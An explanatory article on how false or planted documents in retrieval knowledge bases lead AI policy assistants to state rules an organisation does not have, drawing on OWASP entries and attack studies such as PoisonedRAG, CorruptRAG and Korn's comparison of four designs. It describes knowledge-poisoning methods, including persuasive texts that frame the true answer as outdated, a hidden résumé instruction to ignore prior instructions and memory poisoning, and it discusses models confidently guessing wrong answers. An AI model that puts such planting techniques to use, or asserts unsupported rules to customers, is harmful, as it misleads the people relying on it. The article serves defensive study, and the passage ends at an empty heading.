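# False Policy Statements from Poisoned AI Knowledge Bases

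## How a policy assistant finds its answers and how false content gets in

A policy assistant is an AI system that answers questions about an organisation's rules, such as how long a customer has to return a purchase, what a late payment costs or who qualifies for a benefit. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. Training enables the model to write fluently and gives it broad general knowledge, but does not reliably teach it a particular shop's current return policy. Organisations therefore connect the model to a knowledge base, a collection of their own documents that the system searches before it answers. If one of these documents is false, the assistant can make a false policy statement, that is, assert a rule the organisation does not have.

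Suppose a hypothetical shop gives customers 30 days to return a purchase. Its knowledge base contains one page with the correct rule and a false page that lists the return window as 90 days. A customer asks the assistant whether she can still return a jacket she bought 60 days ago, which the real rule doesn't allow.

### From documents to an answer

Engineers call the design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A system fetches passages from a knowledge base, and a language model writes its answer from them. *Poisoning the Well*, a guide from the security training company 8kSec, describes RAG as the default way to connect a language model to an organisation's own data.

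Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, or chunks, often a few hundred words long, because a whole staff handbook covers too many topics to match well against a single question. Cutting can itself cause errors. Suppose the shop's 90-day page was once a Christmas promotion, with the promotion's dates in the heading. If the software cuts just below the heading, the passage that follows offers 90 days but gives no dates.

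A separate model, the encoder, then turns each passage into a vector. A vector is a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, and a good encoder gives texts about similar things nearby coordinates. The system keeps all the vectors in an index. When the customer's question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and a component called the retriever scores the passages by how close they lie to it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, a paper on attacking such systems, give the standard form of the score for a question Q and a passage T:

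S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim is usually the dot product or cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so vectors pointing the same way score 1.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for the shop example. Suppose the customer's question has the vector (4, 3), the true page (3, 4), the false page (12, 5) and a page on delivery times (0, 1). The false page scores highest at 63/65, or about 0.97, followed by the true page at 24/25, or 0.96, and the delivery page at 0.60. These values are made up, and with slightly different wording the true page could have come first. The formula has no term for whether a passage is correct. Both return pages score high because they are about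 returns and share most of their words.

The retriever passes on only the k highest-scoring passages, where k is a small number that the engineers set. The software pastes these passages into the prompt, the text that the model works from, along with the question and usually an instruction to answer from the supplied material. With k = 2, the shop's model receives both return pages, but with k = 1 it receives only the false one, and the prompt contains no sign of a contradiction.

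The model then writes an answer from both pages. It might report the conflict, settle on 30 days, or tell the customer that she has 90 days and can send the jacket back. That last answer reads exactly like a correct one, and 8kSec point out that the false content comes with the authoritative tone of a grounded reply. Schneider (2026), in *RAG security*, observes that builders treat the user's question as untrusted and the retrieved text as trusted, although both end up in the same prompt.

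### Poisoning, document error and hallucination

The pipeline processes the 90-day page the same way no matter how it got into the knowledge base, but the page's origin matters a great deal to the shop.

Someone may have put the false content in the knowledge base on purpose. A reseller might want refunds on unsold stock, or a competitor might want to anger the shop's customers. Planting false content so that the assistant repeats it is called knowledge poisoning. Lu and colleagues explain that the older attack of poisoning training data alters what the model has learned, while knowledge poisoning changes only the external documents and takes effect without retraining. In their experiments, the attacker can add one document for each question he wants to corrupt, but he cannot edit or delete existing documents. He creates the false document without using the target's language model or knowing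 which encoder its retriever uses. He does need to know the question, but an outsider can guess that customers ask a shop about returns.

The page may also be an honest mistake. Perhaps nobody took down the Christmas promotion, an employee pasted in a sister company's terms, or management dropped a more generous policy after a draft of it had gone into the folder that the software indexes. These are document errors, meaning false, outdated or contradictory content that got in without hostile intent.

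Sources differ on whether the term "data poisoning" covers accidents. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* uses it for both intentional and unintentional contamination. The document comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of software risks are widely used by security teams. The broad definition suits someone auditing an index, since both kinds of contamination leave bad text in it. It is less helpful for someone asking how often attacks occur, because an expired promotion left in the index by mistake also counts as poisoning.

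A model can hallucinate a policy even when the knowledge base contains no false page. Suppose the customer asks whether she can return a gift without a receipt, and none of the shop's documents deal with gifts. A plain top-k retriever still returns its k best matches, however poor. The model may decline to answer, as the shop would want, or it may invent a rule, such as that gifts qualify for store credit within 14 days. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* attributes such inventions to models filling gaps with statistical patterns. A good document lowers the risk, but Lu and colleagues note that retrieval neither eliminates hallucinations nor guarantees correct answers. The assistant could have the 30-day page in its prompt and still write 45 days.

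Customers see the same wrong answer whatever the cause. A screenshot, often the only evidence the public sees, doesn't show whether the answer came from a bad document or the model made it up. To find the cause, the shop needs a record of the passages the retriever supplied for that conversation. OWASP recommends keeping such logs in a form that nobody can alter. If a logged passage contains the 90-day figure, the fault lies in the documents, and the page's edit history may show who added it and when. If no logged passage supports the answer, the model made it up. Intent is harder to establish because a malicious edit from an employee's account leaves the same trace as a careless one.

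### False facts and planted instructions

Security work on language models has concentrated on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model to follow. The attack is possible because a model receives everything as a single stream of text. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide from a security training company, lists the developer's instructions, the user's question, retrieved documents and old conversation history as parts of that stream. Nothing in the stream marks which parts the model should treat as instructions. In an example from OWASP, a job applicant adds a line of white text to the white background of a résumé, telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and recommend the candidate. The system reads the line, which the recruiter doesn't see.

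At the shop, an injection might be a sentence telling the assistant to disregard all other pages and approve every return. The 90-day page states a return window in the same form as the true page and contains no commands. The model uses it as it is supposed to use any retrieved passage. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) calls manipulation through biased, misleading or false information an attack by content, and argues that existing defences fail against it because they look for hidden commands.

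Lu and colleagues also distinguish their attack, which uses declarative misinformation, from prompt injection, though they describe the two as having related aims. Their example is a passage about the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. It acknowledges that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise as Willoughby, then cites fictitious, newly catalogued studio contracts as having corrected the credit to Hugh Grant. The passage contains no instructions to the model, so a filter that searches for them will find none.

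A careful reviewer may notice an instruction to ignore other pages without knowing anything about the shop, because it looks out of place in a returns policy. Recognising a false return window requires knowing the shop's actual policy. Schlichtkrull proposes automated fact-checking as the defence, which suits claims that can be checked against independent sources. It is harder to apply to a shop's own rules, because the shop is the only authority on them, and a checker that consults its knowledge base will find the false 90-day page there.

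The line between data poisoning and prompt injection is not always clear. OWASP files the résumé under data poisoning, although the applicant planted an instruction. An attacker can also combine the methods, as in a false policy page that ends with an instruction to disregard older versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines prompt injection as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, which, read broadly, would also cover the 90-day page. Before comparing figures for "RAG poisoning" from different sources, it is worth checking whether the planted text contained factual claims or commands.

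### Where false content enters

Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a document, and leave open whether any particular deployment would allow it. That is the first question for an organisation. OWASP lists insiders, prompts, initial data loading and unverified data providers as sources of bad content. The routes below are more specific and use invented examples from the shop, some hostile and some innocent.

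| Entry point | Who can write there | How "90 days" could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Editable wiki | Staff, contractors, anyone with a stolen login | An employee copies a sister company's terms, or an intruder changes one digit |
| Support tickets | Any customer | A customer writes that "your colleague confirmed 90 days", and the software indexes closed tickets |
| Uploaded files | Customers, suppliers, job applicants | A supplier's PDF contains the supplier's own 90-day terms |
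| Scraped web pages | Whoever runs the site or can post on it | A crawler collects a forum post or a copycat page |
| Third-party feeds | The provider, or someone who breaks into its systems | A marketplace changes its default terms and the feed delivers them overnight |
| Agent memory | The assistant itself, from its conversations | A customer insists on 90 days and the assistant saves it as a fact |

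Of these routes, only the wiki normally requires an account inside the organisation; anyone with a complaint can file a support ticket. HackerDNA advises testers to list everything that reaches the model's prompt and to treat any source an outsider can write to as a possible route for injection. Testers can use the same list to find where an outsider could plant a false fact. Human review of new documents helps only if reviewers can see all the text the software reads. They will miss hidden text in an uploaded file, whether it contains an instruction or a false number. To counter hidden text, OWASP recommends using extraction software that ignores formatting and detects concealed content, and validating every document before it enters the knowledge base.

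Agent memory is the newest of these routes. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, and many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, warns that an injection in persistent memory or in a RAG store outlasts the session and affects every later interaction that draws on that store. The warning is about injected instructions, but a stored falsehood persists for the same reason.

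Memory also makes hallucinations harder to distinguish from document errors. Suppose that on Monday the assistant invents the 14-day rule for gifts and saves a note of the conversation. On Thursday another customer asks about gifts, and the retriever finds the note. Thursday's log will show a faulty record as the source of the rule, although Monday's log would have shown that the model invented it. Archived chat transcripts can cause the same problem if the software indexes them.

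Security writers compile lists like the one in the table by asking who could write to a store, so the table does not show how many attacks have happened.

### How OWASP classifies the problem

OWASP first published its Top 10 for applications built on language models in 2023. The third edition appeared in August 2026 and renumbered most of the entries. OWASP (2026) describes it as the work of hundreds of AI security experts. Three of its entries are relevant to false policy statements.

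| Entry | 2025 list | 2026 list | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | Someone plants the 90-day page |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | The index stores the page and the retriever ranks it |
| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 | The assistant gives the customer 90 days |

The code LLM09 has therefore changed its meaning, and a reference to it without a year is ambiguous.

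OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. In pre-training, a model learns from general data; fine-tuning adapts it to a task, and embedding converts text into vectors. Most of the entry concerns training, and only its mention of embedding relates to knowledge bases. Several of its remedies also suit a document store, such as tracking where data came from and using version control to detect tampering.

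According to HackerDNA, OWASP's 2026 edition explicitly lists retrieval augmentation as a stage at which poisoning can happen. HackerDNA adds that nobody can patch such damage and that the remedy is to revalidate data, retrain the model or replace it. This overstates the difficulty of removing a planted page, because the shop can delete the page and rebuild the index without repairing the model. Copies of the false content may still survive in the agent's memory or in a semantic cache, which stores earlier answers and reuses them for similar questions.

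Vector and Embedding Weaknesses is the entry closest to the pipeline. Its 2025 text covers weaknesses in how systems generate, store and retrieve vectors, including deliberate poisoning and errors caused by contradictions between data sources. The shop has contradictory data even without an attacker, because one page lists 30 days and another lists 90. Accounts of the 2026 version differ slightly. Invicti calls the scope unchanged, while SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, describes an entry that spans RAG, AI memory and semantic search. The 2025 text does not mention memory.

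OWASP's Misinformation entry covers the assistant's output. In 2025, OWASP defined misinformation as false or misleading information that appears credible. The entry replaced an earlier one called Overreliance and still covers the habit of trusting generated content without verifying it. The 2026 definition, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, extends to incorrect, incomplete or unsupported output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. The extension matters for the shop once the assistant can issue refunds, because a payment system acts on the figure it receives, while a clerk who reads "90 days" may remember the real rule. Misinformation also moved up the ranking because recorded incidents placed it far higher than the practitioners' vote did.

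In its 2025 entry on misinformation, OWASP names hallucination as a major cause, and biased training data and incomplete information as contributors. It does not list false documents in the knowledge base. Its first recommended remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which it also recommends in the poisoning entry as a way to reduce hallucinations. This is sound advice against hallucination, because a model that receives the correct page can take the shop's return window from it instead of producing a guess that will often be wrong. Retrieval also puts the rule in a text that the shop's staff can read and correct, rather than in the model's internal numbers.

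But the remedy is only as reliable as the knowledge base it draws on, and OWASP's entry on vectors describes how attackers and accidents can contaminate that knowledge base. OWASP's recommendation accounts for this risk by calling for "relevant and verified information from trusted external databases". A retriever judges relevance by measuring how close a passage is to the question, but the people who add and remove content have to verify it and decide which sources to trust. In the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP asks for grounding in authoritative and current sources. An old Christmas promotion on the shop's own server would pass as authoritative, and only a check of its date would keep it out of the answer.

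## Why one false document can outweigh many true ones

The shop may have hundreds of accurate pages about deliveries, gift cards and warranties, but they don't stop the assistant from using the false 90-day page to answer a question about returns. The assistant answers each question from only a handful of passages, and few documents are candidates when the question is about returns.

### Two conditions for a false answer

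In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) treat poisoning as an optimisation problem. The attacker wants the model to give his chosen answer to as many targeted questions as possible, but he can influence it only through the k passages that the retriever passes on. A planted passage must therefore meet two conditions to change an answer. The retrieval condition requires it to be among those k passages. The generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when that passage is the only one in the prompt. Zou and colleagues reason that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

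They call both conditions necessary. The first certainly is, since a passage outside the prompt can't affect the answer. The second is more of a working assumption, because a passage might fail alone but succeed beside another that supports it, or succeed alone but fail beside the true page. The outcome for the customer depends on whether the model adopts the false claim given all the passages it receives.

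A passage can meet only one of the two conditions. Zou and colleagues mention earlier attack texts made of meaningless characters, which retrievers picked for all kinds of questions but which could not steer the answer. A clause deep in a supplier's contract might state a 90-day window convincingly but never rank high enough to reach the prompt. An ordinary returns page easily meets both conditions because it is about returns and gives a number. The expired Christmas promotion also meets both, though no attacker planted it, so the analysis applies to document errors as well as poisoning.

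Retrieval comes down to a ranking. For a question vector q and a passage vector t, the cosine similarity is

cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖)

where ‖q‖ and ‖t‖ are the lengths of the vectors. A passage makes the top k whenever fewer than k others score higher. The shop could add ten thousand more delivery pages with the earlier example's score of 0.60, and the false page, at 0.97, would still come first. With k = 5, it would take five passages scoring above 0.97 on that same question to keep it out. A large knowledge base therefore offers little protection. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones, and the attack still usually succeeded.

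### Multiplying the probabilities

The two conditions combine into a short formula:

P(false answer) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula counts only false answers that come from the false page, so it leaves out cases in which the model generates "90 days" without relying on that page.

Suppose the false page reaches the prompt for 90% of refund questions, and the model adopts its claim in 60% of those cases. Then 54% of refund questions get a false answer (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54), or about 108 a day if customers ask 200. In this invented example, halving either rate would cut the false answers to about 54 a day.

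| Change | P(retrieved) | P(adopted given retrieved) | P(false answer) | False answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 108 |
| Halve retrieval | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 54 |
| Halve adoption | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 54 |
| Halve both | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 27 |

Halving either factor spares the same 54 customers a false answer, so the shop can start with whichever is easier to reduce. In practice, changing one setting often affects both. With k = 1, the false page might be the only page retrieved for half the questions, and with nothing to contradict it, the model might repeat its claim 95% of the time, giving 95 false answers a day. Raising k to 5 retrieves the true page more often, but also the false one, and the shop could end up back at 108 false answers a day.

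The formula doesn't give values for the two probabilities, so a shop would have to measure both on its own system. The first depends on the encoder, on k, on the competing pages and on how customers phrase their questions. The second depends on the model, its instructions and the other passages in the prompt. The shop would also need to know the chance that a false page gets into the knowledge base, because the formula covers only pages that are already there.

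Experiments confirm that the two factors can vary independently, and that what a passage says can matter more than where it ranks. Lu and colleagues compared five attacks, each limited to one planted document per question. On one set of questions, every attack got at least one planted document into the top five every time, yet the share of false answers ranged from 30% to 91%. The retrieval figure is somewhat inflated because it also counts documents planted for a different question. The most successful attack's document ranked first for only 47% of questions in that set, while a much less successful attack's document ranked first for 90%.

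### Retrieved text against memory

Researchers call it a "knowledge conflict" when a model's sources disagree. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) sets out a common division into three kinds. Retrieved text can contradict what the model learned in training, retrieved passages can contradict one another, and training can leave a model with inconsistent answers that surface when a question is reworded.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested how five models handle conflicts between a text and their memory. Each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, was preceded by a single sentence with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Often the models had no correct memory to contradict the sentence. Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62%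 of the questions correctly.

The models kept their remembered answers more often when they first answered from memory and then received the contradicting sentence. Even so, Claude switched to the wrong answer in 85.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84.0%. Switching was most common for obscure facts. Claude switched on 95.3% of questions about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, compared with 71.7% for those with the most.

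One shop's return window is more obscure than anything on that scale. Unless the shop is famous, the model has probably learned nothing about its policy that could contradict the false page. *DenialRAG* (2026) suggests that stronger models may resist false text more often because they check it against what they know, but they can't do this for a policy they never learned. General knowledge helps only when the number is absurd, such as a return window of 900 days. A false window of 90 days would not stand out, because that length is normal in retail.

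The instructions matter even more than how well known the fact is. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed the false sentence every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it only 6% of the time, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 71% of the time. Policy assistants usually work under something like the first instruction because the shop wants customers to hear its own rules. The second instruction wouldn't help with a return window that the model never learned.

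Older studies seem to disagree about how readily models follow retrieved text. Jeripity Venkata contrasts a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed the text about 96% of the time. The proposed explanation is the quality of the false text, though Jeripity Venkata did not test this directly. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written around the false answer. If the explanation is right, the shop has reason to worry, because changing 30 to 90 on a returns page creates no mismatch with the rest of the page.

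None of these experiments used a private policy. Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about films, books and other creative works, and the paper cites earlier evidence that results from artificial conflicts do not reliably carry over to real retrieval systems. The expectation that systems will often adopt false policies is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one.

### One passage against another

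The true page often reaches the prompt too. When passages conflict, models tend to prefer the one that agrees with what they learned in training, but training doesn't help them choose between claims about the shop's return window.

The true passages may not have much of a majority either. Dozens of passages might name the director of a famous film, but a small shop may state its return window on a single page. With k = 5, the prompt could contain the true page, the false page and three accurate passages about gift cards, delivery and repairs. Only the first two would answer the customer's question about the return window, one correctly and one falsely. The shop could repeat the rule on more pages, but then it would have to update every copy when the policy changed, and any copy it missed would become a document error.

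Models are not very good at resolving such disagreements. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 cases in which the supplied passages disagree. The misinformation cases were based partly on scientific claims, with false evidence added in the same style as the real evidence. The best model, GPT-5, was right 61.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 38.6%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Yang and colleagues could also detect the conflict in the internal activations of two open models, so a model may answer wrongly even when its activations reflect the disagreement.

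The order of the passages also matters. When Yang and colleagues asked models to summarise conflicting passages, the models relied more on the earlier ones. In one type of task, the first passage accounted for 69% of the influence on a small Llama model's summary. Many systems paste passages into the prompt in order of score, which would put the false page first in the shop example. However, summarising is a different task from giving a short answer about refunds, and Lu and colleagues' results show that a lower-ranked falsehood can still determine the answer.

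Real policies change, so a false page that contradicts the true one can look like an update. A careful employee who found two versions would follow the newer one. In Yang and colleagues' tests on conflicts over time, the best model scored only 68.0%. But even a model that always picked the latest version would choose the false page if it carried the later date. A date check can catch an expired promotion, but it will stop an attacker only if the attacker cannot set the date.

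The keynote paper *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), however, reports that models are harder to persuade with new text about facts that change over time or are in dispute. A likely reason is that training exposed the models to competing versions of those facts. This might offer some protection to a large retailer whose past policies appear across the web, but little to a shop whose policy the model never encountered. Jeripity Venkata, working with mostly stable facts, found no separate effect of how often people had edited the subject's entry in the Wikidata database.

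### Why the answer sounds certain

If only the false page reaches the prompt, nothing there gives a reason to doubt it. The page states plainly that customers have 90 days, and developers train the model to turn such material into a fluent reply. The model therefore sounds as sure as a new employee would with the same page in front of her.

Training on human feedback can add to the effect. People rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that this training can amplify overconfident language.

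In the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that training and testing both encourage models to guess. In pretraining, a model easily learns regular patterns such as spelling, but no pattern lets it work out an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that a model's error rate on such facts after pretraining will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A small shop's return window is a similarly arbitrary fact.

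Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the shop's model has both return pages and no way to choose between them, a guess scores half a point on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

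They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs three points, so the coin-flip between 30 and 90 days would lose one point on average. Declining, which scores zero, becomes the better choice.

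*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, tested such rules on four leading models from late 2025. The models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but with penalties of three and nine points, all four still scored below zero, lower than a program that never answered would have scored.

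Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that models with retrieval still have an incentive to guess when the search yields no confident answer. That could explain the wrong answers given to the customer whose gift question matches no page and the one whose question brings up two contradictory pages. It doesn't explain the confident answer when only the false page comes up, because the model has no need to guess. They also describe a simple system that would never hallucinate, which answers from a fixed database of questions and answers and says "I don't know" to everything else. If someone entered the false 90-day figure in that database, the system would repeat it every time.

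Sources disagree about whether guessing is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical argument that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. The two positions are compatible if declining doesn't count as an error.

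Getting a model to decline for the right reasons is harder. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposed scoring rule on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the stakes. The larger models in the *Nature* study did respond to the stakes, so Moon's result may not apply to them.

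Training may work better than prompting. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" can cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A policy assistant trained this way might say that it has no rule on gifts, or that two pages disagree about returns. But if a customer's question retrieves only the false page, the assistant would probably still tell her confidently that she has 90 days.

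## Laboratory attacks on general question sets

Researchers measure how often planted documents change answers by attacking their own systems. They take questions with known answers, choose a false answer to each, add the planted text to the knowledge base and ask the questions. The attack success rate is the share of questions for which the system gives the chosen false answer. Clean accuracy is the share it answers correctly with nothing planted.

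Most of the questions come from public collections. The most popular, Natural Questions, pairs queries that people typed into Google with passages from Wikipedia. Typical questions are about who holds a sports record or when something happened. Company rules differ from such facts in several ways that affect the results. One experiment uses building regulations, which are more like company rules.

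### From five planted texts to one

The most often quoted success rate for these attacks, about 90%, comes from PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three collections and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question. They planted five texts per question, and the retriever gave the answering model five passages. When Google's PaLM 2 answered the questions, the attack succeeded on 97% of those from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across eight models, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%, although the attacker knew nothing about the retriever.

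However, the planted texts left little room for true passages. On Natural Questions, they filled an average of 4.8 of the five places in the prompt, so at least four prompts in five contained no other passages. The attack succeeded less often when the retriever passed on more than five passages and true ones were included. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a shop that has both a false returns page and a true one. Zou and colleagues also ran a more informative control, in which they planted copies of the question with no answer in them. The retriever picked these every time, so they met the retrieval condition, but they failed the generation condition because the system gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions.

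Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that an attacker can seldom plant enough texts to outnumber the true ones. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question, which presents the correct answer as out of date so that any true passages retrieved with it look like old versions. It succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, depending on the collection and on which of four OpenAI models wrote the answers. PoisonedRAG, when limited to one text per question, succeeded on 48% to 83%. Giving the model 30 passages instead of five made little difference to CorruptRAG's success rate.

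The attacker has to know the correct answer to discredit it. If a shop publishes its return window on its website, the attacker can look it up.

### One planted document, four designs

Most of these tests used the simplest kind of system, which searches once and then answers. When Zou and colleagues attacked an agent that could search repeatedly, the success rate dropped to between 52% and 72%, even with five planted texts per question. Korn (2026) examined the effect of system design much more thoroughly in *Architecture Matters*.

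Korn compared four designs that all used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the same 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Each attack planted one document per question. Korn kept only questions for which a passage with the correct answer ranked in the top ten, so that every design could find that answer, and dropped questions whose supposedly false answer was arguably right. This left 921 questions.

- **Plain retrieval** fetches ten passages, and the model answers from them.
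- **The agentic design** lets the model run its own searches. It can rephrase a query, search again or open a particular document before it answers.
- **The debate design** gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue over several rounds, and another copy writes the final answer.
- **The recursive design** collects every passage from each Wikipedia article that appears in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages. The model then writes short programs to search and compare them.

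Korn tested each design with nothing planted, with a persuasive document of the CorruptRAG type, and with a plain false passage. The success rates below count only questions that the design answered correctly with nothing planted, so they exclude errors it would have made without the attack.

| Design | Clean accuracy | Success of persuasive document | Success of plain false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
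| Plain retrieval | 92.0% | 81.9% | 30.7% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 43.8% | 9.4% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

Three of the designs are about equally accurate without an attack, yet the persuasive document fooled plain retrieval more than three times as often as the recursive design. Korn could not establish why. The recursive design may compare sources better, or the planted document may have less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten. The extra reading also slows the recursive design, whose median answer took 79.5 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds for plain retrieval and 11 for the agentic design. Few customers in a chat window would wait that long for an answer.

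The success rates also include many answers that never commit to the false claim. The debate design endorsed the attacker's answer in only 14 of its 921 responses to the persuasive document. Most of its other responses counted as successful attacks must have listed the true and false answers side by side, which it did 52% of the time. This made it fairly safe but not very useful. Even with no planted document, it failed to settle on an answer to 41% of the questions.

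The difference matters for a policy assistant because a customer who hears that one page lists 30 days and another 90 knows to ask someone. If only endorsements of a wrong answer count, the persuasive document produced them in about 73% of responses from plain retrieval, 29% each from the agentic and recursive designs, and 1.5% from the debate design. The recursive design has no lead over the agentic one on this count, partly because it made more mistakes of its own. It gave wrong answers to about 7% of questions when nothing was planted, compared with 2% for the agentic design.

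Systems that got the answer right rarely warned the user about the false document. The AI model that graded the responses found such warnings in 7.5% of answers from plain retrieval and 14.9% of answers from the agentic design. These figures are too high, because human grading showed that about half of the warnings the AI grader reported were not there.

### A plain false passage

The plain false passage resembles a document error more closely than anything else in these experiments. Korn had a language model write 80 to 120 words in the style of the surrounding Wikipedia text, stating the wrong answer with some invented detail. Korn did not design the passage to rank highly or to discredit other sources.

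With plain retrieval, the false passage reached the top ten for about 61.5% of questions. When it did, the attack succeeded on 49.3% of the questions that the system had otherwise answered correctly. Overall, Korn found that this ordinary false passage spoiled 30.7% of the answers, very close to the product of the two rates, about 30%.

The agentic design did best here, going wrong on 9.4% of questions. The recursive design read so widely that it picked up the false passage for 94.5% of questions, and it went wrong on 16.1%. On these figures, an organisation mainly worried about old and mistaken pages would do better with the agentic design, which is also about seven times faster.

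The agentic system's advantage may not carry over to a shop. In several of Korn's examples, the system rejected the false claim because most of the documents it found agreed on another answer. If a shop has one true returns page and one false one, there is no majority. GPT-5-mini had also probably learned many of the Wikipedia answers in training, but it would not have learned a small shop's rules. Both differences suggest that the laboratory figures are too low for company rules.

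The invented passage is an imperfect stand-in for a real mistake in other respects. A model wrote it to answer a given question, whereas the shop's Christmas promotion was written without a customer's question in mind and so might rank lower. On the other hand, the promotion was once true, and it has the shop's name and the same wording as the real page.

### Persuasion and ranking

The persuasive document beat the plain passage in every design, and there are two possible reasons. It was easier to find, reaching the model for nearly every question. It may also have been more convincing once the model read it. To separate the two, Korn looked at the questions for which both documents reached the model, each in its own test run. On those questions retrieval was equal, so any remaining difference in success should come from the text:

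framing effect = success of persuasive document − success of plain passage, where both reached the model

ranking effect = total gap − framing effect

Over all 921 questions, attacks on plain retrieval succeeded 83.0% of the time with the persuasive document and 32.8% with the plain passage, a gap of 50.2 percentage points. The gap was still 32.2 points on questions where both documents reached the model, which leaves 18.0 points attributable to ranking.

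| Design | Total gap (points) | Framing effect | Ranking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 50.2 | 32.2 | 18.0 |
| Agentic | 34.5 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| Recursive | 8.4 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Debate | 17.7 | −1.8 | 19.5 |

Framing accounts for most of the gap in three of the four designs, but in the debate design its effect is indistinguishable from zero. Korn suggests that the debate removes the persuasive language before the final answer. Alternatively, persuasion may have little effect on a system that usually lists both answers. The subtraction doesn't prove causation in any design, and questions that retrieve a plain false passage may differ from those that don't.

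The persuasive language also often reached the user. Among the agentic design's wrong answers, 63% repeated some of the planted document's wording about outdated or incorrect sources, compared with 34% for plain retrieval. At the shop, the assistant might tell the customer that some older pages still list 30 days but the window is now 90, which would give her good reason to think it had checked.

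Short answers seem especially easy to replace. The persuasive document succeeded against all four designs on 119 questions, whose correct answers had a median length of 15 characters ("30 days" has seven). It failed against all four on 114 questions, whose correct answers had a median length of 56. Korn tentatively suggests that this is because a name or number has more plausible substitutes than an explanation in several parts.

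### More true passages

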